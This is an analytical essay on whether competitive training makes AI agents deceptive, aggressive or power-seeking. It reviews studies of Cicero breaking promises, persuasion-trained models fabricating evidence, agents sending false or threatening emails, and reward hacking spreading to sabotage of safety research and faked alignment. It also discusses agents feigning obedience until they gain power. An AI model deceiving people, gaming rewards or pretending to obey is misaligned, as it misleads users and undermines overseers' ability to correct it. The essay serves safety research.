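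Suppose Player 1 checks and Player 2 holds the Jack. The Jack loses to both other cards, so Player 2 can win only by betting and getting Player 1 to fold. If Player 2 never bluffed like this, a Player 1 with the Queen would know that every bet meant a King, and would always fold. If Player 2 always bluffed, Player 1 would do better to call. Let b be the probability that Player 2 bets the Jack. For a Player 1 with the Queen, folding costs 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips from a Jack and loses 2 to a King, which Player 2 always bets, so the average result of calling is

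(2b − 2) / (1 + b)

This equals −1, the same as folding, when b = 1/3. Player 2 therefore plays optimally by betting the Jack, the worst card, one time in three. Player 1 can open by betting the Jack at any rate from 0 to 1/3, as long as they bet the King three times as often. They lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand whichever rate they choose.

A program could follow these rules with a random number generator and no representation of what its opponent believes. It would keep bluffing without anything resembling a wish to mislead. Larger poker programs bluff for the same reason. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pluribus, a program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, made a large bet without the best cards and scared professional players into folding.

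Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. By that definition, the poker program Pluribus deceives, and so does an optimal player of Kuhn poker. The definition is sensible for judging risk, since a victim loses the same money whether the agent is following a strategy suited to one game or has a broader drive to deceive. But it doesn't distinguish between the two. Showing a drive requires evidence that the agent also deceives outside its training setting, and blaming competition for it requires a comparison with similar agents trained without rivals. The best-known studies lack that evidence, the comparison, or both.

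### Fighting over apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind provided the clearest early evidence on aggression in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They trained pairs of agents in two simple grid worlds. In the first, Gathering, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set time. Agents can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while, which earns no points but leaves all the apples to the shooter.

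After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or a hit kept the rival away for a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training, and if an agent's rate of fire changed later, it almost always rose. But where apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the agents that gave the most weight to future rewards did not learn to attack.

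In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the designers can make a joint capture worth more than a solitary one. The wolves hunted together more often as this bonus and the distance increased. Some pairs met before looking for the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

The researchers also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of each behaviour, since hitting a moving rival is harder than picking up apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than chasing prey alone. More capable learners became better at whichever difficult behaviour was rewarded, which counts against the idea that becoming more capable through competition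 automatically makes agents more aggressive.

A control without rivals would be of little use, because an agent trained alone would have nobody to shoot. Comparing rich and poor worlds is more informative, and it shows that a rival's presence was not enough to produce attacks. The study doesn't report whether agents trained in a poor world kept firing after moving to a rich one, which would have been a simple test for a drive to attack. The behaviour of XLand's agents in Chicken varied with the opponent, which is a small hint that aggression depends on the situation.

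### Negotiators and a Diplomacy player

In the same year, Facebook's researchers reported deception by agents that bargain with people in ordinary English (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between humans, then trained by RL to get better deals. Some pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. According to a passage that Park and colleagues quote, the agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

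Nobody designed the trick, but the agents may have learned it from the thousands of human negotiations they were trained on, since people do the same thing when they haggle. RL agents got better results against people than agents trained only to imitate, but that comparison of scores doesn't establish how much of the pretence came from RL. The agents could only bargain, so the behaviour could not have appeared in any other setting.

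Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, caused a longer argument. It plays Diplomacy, a board game of conquest in which players negotiate alliances in private and can break them. Meta's researchers tried to make Cicero honest by training it on a "truthful" subset of their data and training it to write messages that matched the moves it expected to make. They called it "largely honest and helpful" and said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

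Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and concluded that these claims were false. Three of their examples differ in how much they prove:

- As Austria, Cicero agreed not to attack Russia and later attacked. When the human player asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to betray it first.
- As France, Cicero arranged with Germany to trick England. It promised to defend England if anybody invaded the North Sea, then told Germany that it was ready to attack.
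- After a ten-minute breakdown, another player asked where Cicero had been. It replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The attack on Russia is compatible with Meta's account, because a player can make a sincere promise and then break it after finding a better move the next turn. The message about the girlfriend was false, but it looks more like an imitation of human chat than part of a plan. The North Sea case is the hardest to excuse because, as Park and colleagues stress, Cicero made the promise after it had agreed to the betrayal. At a minimum, training Cicero to be honest didn't reliably make it honest in a game that rewards betrayal.

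*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most games of Diplomacy, but finds that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. The paper lists keeping words and actions consistent among the skills a true master of the game would need. Some of Cicero's broken promises may therefore have come from poor coordination between its messages and its moves rather than from skilled manipulation. There was no version of Cicero trained without opponents to compare it with, and it could not act outside Diplomacy.

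### Power in adventure stories

Early evidence on power-seeking came mostly from MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark built from text adventure games. An agent picks actions from a menu and earns reward for reaching the story's goals. The benchmark separately scores harms along the way, such as deceiving other characters or gaining power over them.

According to Park and colleagues' summary of the results, RL agents trained without ethical restraints were the best at reaching their goals and also behaved unethically most often. Language models such as GPT-4 faced a similar trade-off between success and ethical conduct.

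These results are weak evidence about the effects of competition. The other characters follow a script and do not learn, so no rival was pushing the agent to improve. The trade-off may partly reflect the story writers' taste, since an adventure in which scheming never worked would be dull. An agent that seizes a throne because the story awards points for it is using power as a means to score points. Training for reward alone can select harmful actions wherever those actions earn reward, whether or not agents compete with each other.

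### Training language models to please an audience

Interest in the question revived once developers began to train language models for commercial work. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The basic method has three steps:

1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or news story.
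2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, say which message they prefer.
3. The researchers train the model on the message that most of them chose, and discard the other.

A second method also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for several kinds of harm. The models had instructions to stay truthful. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

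| Harm | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on comments too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
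| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Every figure rose except the one for Llama's disinformation on social media. In one case, a trained model was given a report of at least 78 deaths in a bombing and wrote that 80 people had died. Like the simulated customers, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

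El and Zou's headline figures sound more dramatic because they are relative increases:

- 14.0% more deceptive marketing for a 6.3% gain in sales
- 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric for a 4.9% gain in votes
- 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour for a 7.5% gain in engagement.

Only the social media figures all describe the same trained model. For sales, the gain comes from one training method and the rise in deception from the other. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the harms from Qwen.

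Some of these increases are also better supported than others. Qwen's social media disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, and three runs of the checker agreed closely. For Llama's misleading sales pitches, three runs counted 18, 26 and 26 before training, and 28, 26 and 26 afterwards. The 14.0% increase comes from these counts and could easily be noise in the checker.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of by biography. On average, misleading pitches rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. Populist rhetoric need not be false, so the finding that replicated best isn't clearly about deception.

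The study also involved little competition, because the "rivals" were two messages from one model and neither could adapt to the other. Training on preferred outputs is a common way to improve language models, whether or not it is described as a market. El and Zou had no non-competitive control, such as a model trained on messages rated highly on their own, or on messages picked at random. They tested the models on new products, candidates and stories, but only within the tasks used in training. Their study therefore gives moderate evidence that training for approval increases falsehood, but little evidence that rivalry was responsible.

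### Lying to a juror with nobody on the other side

There was no sign of a direct replication by late 2026, but one experiment came close to supplying the missing control. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to persuade without a competitor. The model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence and no one arguing for the defence. After each of three exchanges, another model playing a juror reports how likely it is to convict. The prosecutor's reward is essentially the change in that probability.

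After 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model shifted a stubborn juror's belief by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49. It also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial with such a juror to inventing more than six. By the end, it fabricated evidence in nearly every trial with a stubborn juror and in 73% of trials with a neutral one. Difficulty seems to have increased fabrication much as scarcity increased aggression in Gathering.

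Wei and colleagues also tested the models outside the courtroom, on persuading a buyer to view a house and a patient to change their diet. Neither task had been part of training, but the models made up substantially more claims in both, and for Qwen3-8B the number more than doubled. This is some of the best evidence that rewarded dishonesty can carry over to new settings, although these settings also involved persuasion.

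Some of the falsehoods were not deliberate. When the researchers showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether the evidence supported them, models that had trained for longer were worse at recognising the same fabrications. RL had apparently made the models more willing to say false things and also more careless about the truth, which is dangerous in a prosecutor even without a drive to deceive.

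The two studies used different tasks and training algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether a rival would have made the deception worse. They do show that agents can become deceptive without a rival if they are rewarded for changing somebody's mind and not penalized for lying.

### Rivals without training

Other experiments have put trained models into competition without training them further. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. The agents' instructions were to run a profitable business, and did not mention honesty or deceit. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, a category that included false claims, manipulation, threats and price-fixing.

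The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was low, and 1.65 times as high when the other agent had recently sent one. The link with low stock resembles the result for hungry agents in Gathering, but it weakened when other models classified the emails. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims. Among those with available reasoning, the main classifier found no case in which the agent had explicitly planned to mislead, and often the agent just hadn't checked its facts. Li and colleagues compared the same models' profits with and without competitors, but didn't compare their honesty this way.

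In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote their own instructions after bidding against each other for contracts. Where deception was allowed, one Qwen agent raised its win rate from 12% to 56% and told more lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that deceptive strategies transfer to unseen tasks better than honest ones. However, even without permission to deceive or any chance to adapt, the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of their single-round bids. Competition could hardly have created a tendency that was already so common. Every version of the task also included a rival, so the study has no baseline without one.

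Working with others can also make deception more common. *When Agents Collude* (2026) simulated insider trading and found that groups of agents misbehaved and lied about it more than single agents did. Unlike most other studies, it compared groups with single agents, but it tested coordination between colleagues rather than rivalry.

### Cheating on tests

The most worrying case of behaviour carrying over from training involved ordinary coding tasks. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models trained in coding environments with exploitable loopholes. As *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises it, the models went from reward hacking to much broader misbehaviour, including sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. Adding one line that reframed what the hacking meant cut this spread by 75% to 90%.

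Sabotaging research is very different from passing a faulty coding test, so the study is better evidence of lasting tendencies than anything from Diplomacy or poker, although it involved no rivals. The same cheating also had different effects depending on how the instructions described it. This suggests that reward alone didn't determine what the models learned, contrary to a simple theory that rewarded behaviour becomes a drive.

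Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

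The agents were teammates with fixed networks, so this tests exposure, not competitive training. Much of the effect came from apparent permission. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

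Vaid also checked whether cheating outlasted the situation that had prompted it. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The tendency to cheat depended mostly on what was in the agents' context, as one would expect when their neural networks hadn't changed.

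### Which of the three has support?

The evidence is strongest for deception. Agents learned it in bargaining and persuasion, and in Wei and colleagues' experiment it carried over to tasks outside training. But that experiment had no rival, and the studies that did have rivals can't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of rewarding agents for influencing others. The evidence favours a narrower claim, that models tell more falsehoods when training rewards results and doesn't penalise falsehood, and that some of this carries over to similar tasks.

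There is good evidence that agents trained in competition use aggression as a strategy, but almost none that they develop a drive for it. Agents in the game Gathering attacked when doing so left them more apples, and evolution raised the capture-the-flag agents' reward for tagging opponents. Neither study showed an agent going out of its way to attack when it had nothing to gain.

The evidence is weakest for power-seeking. The agents in MACHIAVELLI took power in stories that rewarded it, but they weren't competing against other learning agents. None of the competitive experiments tested whether an agent would gather power it didn't need.

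A more decisive experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could train three copies of one model as Old Bailey prosecutors: one against a defence lawyer that also learns, one alone with the juror, and one on arguments chosen at random. They could then ask each copy to summarise new evidence for a reader who doesn't have to reach a verdict. If the first copy invented more than the second, the added invention would come from rivalry. If the first copy also took control of files or accounts it didn't need for the summary, that would be a first sign of power-seeking, the drive that matters most.

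## Can the training environment be designed to give agents better motives?

Agents in the game Gathering attacked each other when apples were scarce, so designers could stop the attacks by supplying more apples. But the agents might start attacking again as soon as apples ran short. Better motives would be tendencies to help, obey or be fair that last when the situation changes.

Richard Ngo took up this problem in 2020 in *Shaping safer goals*, a sequence of posts that he calls speculative brainstorming. DeepMind's researchers tested some related ideas, mostly by changing the rewards that agents receive, but didn't test his central proposal of training agents to be obedient.

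### Obedience as a motive

Ngo expected that in a rich world with many agents, nobody would directly reward the most intelligent behaviour. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food, for example, might learn to form coalitions or invent ways to communicate. Supervisors would struggle to mark such behaviour as good or bad, because it isn't clear what counts as bad behaviour in a simulated competition for food.

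Correcting the agents later might not work either. *Multi-agent safety*, the first post in the sequence, describes an agent that learns to amass resources during its long early training and is then briefly trained as a chief executive. It could drop its old goal, or realise that the best way to get resources in the long run is to act obediently until it has more power. Ngo thinks pretence is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while dropping the goal means undoing something that training has rewarded for a very long time.

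He proposes putting instructions from humans, or from characters representing them, into the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want. If a greedy agent is only ever told to gather food, greed and obedience earn the same reward, but when it is told to leave the food alone, only obedience earns the reward.

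Human instructions are expensive, so a later post describes a setup in which agents give most of them. A "planner" receives detailed instructions for a task that it can't do alone. A "worker" gets the same reward as the planner, but the planner gives it only short commands and feedback. The task can change partway through, and each worker serves many planners so that it doesn't just adapt to one. The table shows how workers with four invented motives would do if their commands were about a store of wood.

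| Worker's motive | "Fill the store" | "Burn the wood" | "Fill the store", then "Empty it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the planner | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Hoard wood | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Finish the first order it hears | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Gain power, and obey until it has enough | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Ngo expects this training to affect motives as well as behaviour because any goal other than obedience should fail somewhere if the training is varied enough. But the power-seeking worker in the table passes every test. A commenter argued that agents might follow instructions only because doing so helps them survive and gain resources, just like the chief executive. Ngo replied that obedience training would start much earlier, perhaps 20% of the way through training instead of 99%, and could include orders that work against the agents' other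 motives. He agreed that the concern remained. His reply depends on agents learning to obey before they can reason about pretending to obey.

Workers that learned to obey artificial planners might also not care what humans want, because humans are so different from those planners. Ngo would include humans in some of the training, but thought it would be too expensive to include them in more than a small share. Another commenter noted that any agent could profit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food", so the others would learn to distrust any instruction that wasn't in exactly the usual format.

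### Making agents depend on each other

Ngo also suggested changing the world so that agents gain more by listening. A worker that can't see most of its surroundings has to rely on a planner that can, but one that sees more than the planner will sometimes do better by overriding it. Agents would also listen more if they got most of their knowledge from others, perhaps through a permanent record that they could all read and add to. And if tasks required large groups, an agent would gain little by acting alone, and the others would have a reason to punish disobedience.

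All of these changes make listening useful, but they don't necessarily make agents want to listen. A worker that obeys because it can't see might stop obeying once it has a camera.

Ngo also suggested changing the order of training. He ranked four kinds of training from most to least dangerous: competition between agents, general tasks in a large simulation, limited tasks such as games, and answering questions. He suspected that the more dangerous kinds made it easiest to reach general intelligence, but that the safer ones might be hard mainly at the start. An agent could therefore begin with competition and move to safer training as it became more capable. To stop it from keeping its competitive drives, developers might remove the part of its network responsible for pursuing goals, if they could find it.

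Language models have moved in the opposite direction, from predicting text to carrying out longer and longer tasks, as Ngo noted at the time. Text let developers start with the safer kind of training, so they have much less reason to begin with competition.

### Helping relatives

Ngo's main example of an environment that shaped motives is the evolution of human altruism. Suppose that helping costs the helper c and gives its partner a benefit b. A helper's partner is also a helper with probability p, and a non-helper's partner is a helper with probability q. Helpers do better on average if pb − c > qb, which means

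(p − q)b > c

If b = 3 and c = 1, helpers do better when p exceeds q by more than 1/3. Helping can therefore spread if helpers meet each other often enough. Human ancestors could recognise relatives, watch how others behaved, gossip and choose their partners, all of which brought helpers together. Ngo thinks people would have become even more altruistic if they had been able to observe each other's thoughts, or if their ancestors had often cooperated with other species.

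Designers can also build kinship into the reward. If an agent receives its own reward plus a share r of a relative's, helping increases its total reward when rb > c. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed this rule in the 1960s to explain altruism between relatives, with r as their degree of relatedness. With the same costs and benefits as before, an agent would help a sibling (r = 1/2), because half of 3 is more than 1, but not a cousin (r = 1/8). OpenAI Five's team spirit setting blended rewards in a similar way, but gave every teammate the same weight.

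Ngo expects shared rewards to produce cooperation much more easily than changes to the environment would. But agents that share rewards may still learn to seek resources, because resources are useful for helping others as well as oneself. An AI that favoured its kin might side with other AIs against people, because it has much more in common with its own copies than with any human.

### Guilt and envy

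Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. They used a formula that economists had developed to explain why people in experiments often give up money for the sake of fairness. If N agents receive rewards r₁ to r_N, agent i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

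where the sums run over the other agents j. The number α sets how much an agent dislikes having less than others, a crude model of envy. The number β sets how much it dislikes having more, a crude model of guilt.

Suppose two agents, A and B, have α = 1 and β = 0.5. A is good at picking apples and B is not. A can pick for itself or spend some of its time helping B. B can give up one apple to make A lose three.

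| | A's apples | B's apples | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picks for itself | 6 | 2 | 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 | 2 − 1 × 4 = −2 |
| A helps B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A picks for itself and B fines A | 3 | 1 | 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 − 1 × 2 = −1 |

A selfish A would keep picking because 6 is more than 5, but a guilty A prefers to help. An envious B would pay to fine A because it prefers −1 to −2, though a selfish B never would. The threat of a fine gives even a selfish A a reason to help.

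In the experiments, agents collected apples at different times, so the researchers compared running totals in which older apples counted for less, and let every agent see all the totals. Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

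Ordinary RL agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem by leading two of the five agents to clean regularly. Envy didn't help there, because a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could preserve the apples by fining those that took too many. The group lost a great deal of its reward to these fines.

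Guilt and envy worked largely because they gave agents an early warning. The damage from overpicking comes much later, so agents have trouble learning what caused it, while inequality is visible almost at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the internal rewards, the benefit disappeared. The agents may therefore have learned a better long-term strategy rather than a preference for fairness.

In some smaller games, however, guilty agents gave away apples they could have eaten, which can't have been a strategy for getting more apples. Envious agents destroyed a richer neighbour's apples and gained none themselves, so training for fairness may also produce spite. Both kinds of agent were still maximising the reward they had trained on, which included a penalty for inequality. The study doesn't report whether a guilty agent stayed fair in a game it hadn't trained on. Guilty agents were also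 easy to exploit, and they kept cooperating only when most of the group were guilty agents.

### Meeting strangers

Agents that cooperate with familiar partners may not cooperate with anyone else. Ngo wanted the standard safety test for an AI to place it in an unfamiliar simulated world with AIs it had never met. DeepMind built a partial version of this test called Melting Pot. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) used 21 game worlds and about 85 test scenarios. Agents can train in a world for as long as the developer likes, but during the test they meet players trained separately and can't learn.

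Some scenarios add a few strangers to a group of the trained agents, and others put a few trained agents among strangers, whose customs they have to pick up. A third kind fills the world with copies of one agent to see what happens if everybody behaves as it does. This can reveal that the agent relies on others to do a necessary job. Self-driving cars raise similar problems for a carmaker, since they might be rare on the road at first and common later.

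Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and "prosocial" versions of each of three learning algorithms. The prosocial agents shared all their rewards. Overall, the selfish agents scored higher. Prosocial agents had met only other cooperators in training, so in some games strangers could take advantage of them. But in a version of Cleanup, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. The researchers concluded that good agents need to choose when to be selfish and when to cooperate.

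Generosity did so badly partly because the main score counts only what the tested agents earn. A separate measure counts what the strangers earn, and they usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents. If the aim is AI that benefits the people around it, this measure matters more than the main score.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) extended the test, and 23 teams later competed on 51 scenarios they hadn't seen. In *Beyond the high score* (2025), Tešić, Zhao and colleagues estimated how good each entry was at different kinds of cooperation. The leading entries were more likely than others to score well where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-scoring entries were better cooperators. The winner had reportedly used hand-written rules for particular worlds. Tešić and colleagues suspect that at least one leading team had aimed for scenarios where cooperation made little difference.

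A high score in Melting Pot is therefore weak evidence that an agent cooperates well, and weaker evidence that it has good motives, because an agent skilled at cheating strangers can also score well.

### Societies that punish aggression

Strangers in Melting Pot can exploit a kind agent, but kindness may be safer in a society that punishes bullies. In their 2019 manifesto, Leibo and colleagues describe a possible *self-domestication loop* in human evolution. As groups grew, people had more chances to break the rules, for instance by lashing out at others. Small societies often killed violent members as punishment, so aggressive people became rarer over many generations. The survivors could tolerate people outside their families, which may have encouraged better communication and eventually language. Language made it easier to gossip about offenders and organise their punishment, which continued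 the loop.

The idea is attractive for AI because it changes the members of a society and not just its rules. But it selects only against aggression that others notice and can punish. Killing a bully takes planning and teamwork, so the loop could favour members who are good at organised violence while removing those who lose their temper. The manifesto warns that systems based on reputation encourage cheats to inflate their own reputations. Agents in such a society might become gentle or just good at seeming gentle. The manifesto lists how to create this loop among artificial agents as an open question.

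### Raising AIs in a closed world

The engineer Jacob Cannell tried to deal with pretence by hiding the test from the agents. Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) proposed that developers raise societies of AIs in simulations and select the designs that produce the most altruistic agents. The agents would grow up, learn, cooperate and compete without knowing that their world was simulated, and ideally without the concepts needed to suspect it.

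Panels of human judges would score the agents on choices that affect others. The judges could read the agents' thoughts as well as watch their actions, and developers could train simpler AIs to predict the judges' scores. No information would enter the simulation, so the agents couldn't learn to please the judges. Cannell expected even altruistic agents to start out selfish, as children often do, so he wanted many tests over an agent's life.

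In the final test, one agent wins magical power over its world. It can bring all the other agents back to life by sacrificing itself, or rule forever without them. The designers could then ask the losers which winner's world they would choose to live in.

This is a better test than most, because an agent that believes it has absolute power has no reason to fake kindness to win approval. But selecting between designs still rewards the appearance of kindness. Although the agents never receive their scores, developers would keep the designs that scored best, and these could include some whose agents only seemed kind in the situations the judges had thought of. The mind-reading is meant to catch such cases, so the plan depends on tools that can reliably detect what an AI is thinking.

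A design tested in a simulation might also turn out differently in reality. An AI raised among people would have different experiences and much more to gain from power. A simulated village might not show how an AI treats outsiders, and a larger society would need more computing power. Cannell thought a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, but only if they shared most of their memories and skills, which would make them less varied.

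Language models make this secrecy much harder to maintain. They learn from text that discusses AI, simulations and safety tests, so developers can't assume they won't suspect a test. Cannell had expected general AI to need a design closer to the brain than the transformers of 2022, and such an AI could have been trained without text from the internet.

### Control against creativity

Most of these proposals assume that designers can predict which motives a world will produce. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why predicting motives is especially hard in open-ended systems. They distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the system rewards and what the resulting agents want. A designer who copied evolution in the hope of getting a benevolent intelligence would be rewarding survival and reproduction. The agents would want something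 different from both, just as people enjoy food and sex but use birth control.

A designer who specified everything more tightly would probably get fewer inventions. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies, one where scientists study what they like and publish everything, and one where a central agency chooses their topics and restricts what they can share. The free society makes more discoveries, including more weapons.

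The evidence from biology is mixed. People bred foxes for tameness in 30 generations, which suggests that selection can reshape the products of an open-ended process quite quickly. But an attempt to increase honey production gave rise to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Fox breeders also chose the parents of each generation themselves, which would take a great deal of human work in a simulation with millions of agents.

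Some loss of control might be desirable. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value, such as justice and love, exists because humans stopped serving evolution's only "goal". But they accept that a very capable AI could pursue something worthless, so designers can't rely on intelligence to improve an AI's motives.

They suggest measuring how predictable such systems are while the stakes are low. Researchers could run an open-ended simulation for a while, make several copies of it, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the agents in every copy ended up with similar motives, the starting conditions would give designers some control. If their motives differed widely, a good result in one run would be little reason to expect a good result in the next.

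Richer worlds also make agents harder to inspect. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that an open-ended search might invent new kinds of network, which existing inspection tools may not suit. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance can become ineffective as a system changes, so designers have to keep updating it. OpenAI's researchers had a mild version of this problem in hide-and-seek. Hiders sometimes learned to run off with objects, so the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area.

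### Motives in language models

Language models weaken the objection to Ngo's plan that agents trained to obey simulated creatures might not obey humans. They learn from human writing and are then trained on requests in human language, so they can learn obedience to humans directly. The objection that agents might only pretend to be obedient still applies, and may be stronger, because human writing contains many examples of people who obey only until they can get away with disobeying.

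In the most encouraging result for language models, Anthropic reframed reward hacking with one line in the task description, which greatly reduced its spread to other misbehaviour. This suggests that designers can influence what a model learns from training without removing every opportunity to cheat. But the result concerns the spread of bad behaviour, and a model that misbehaves less often doesn't necessarily care about people more.
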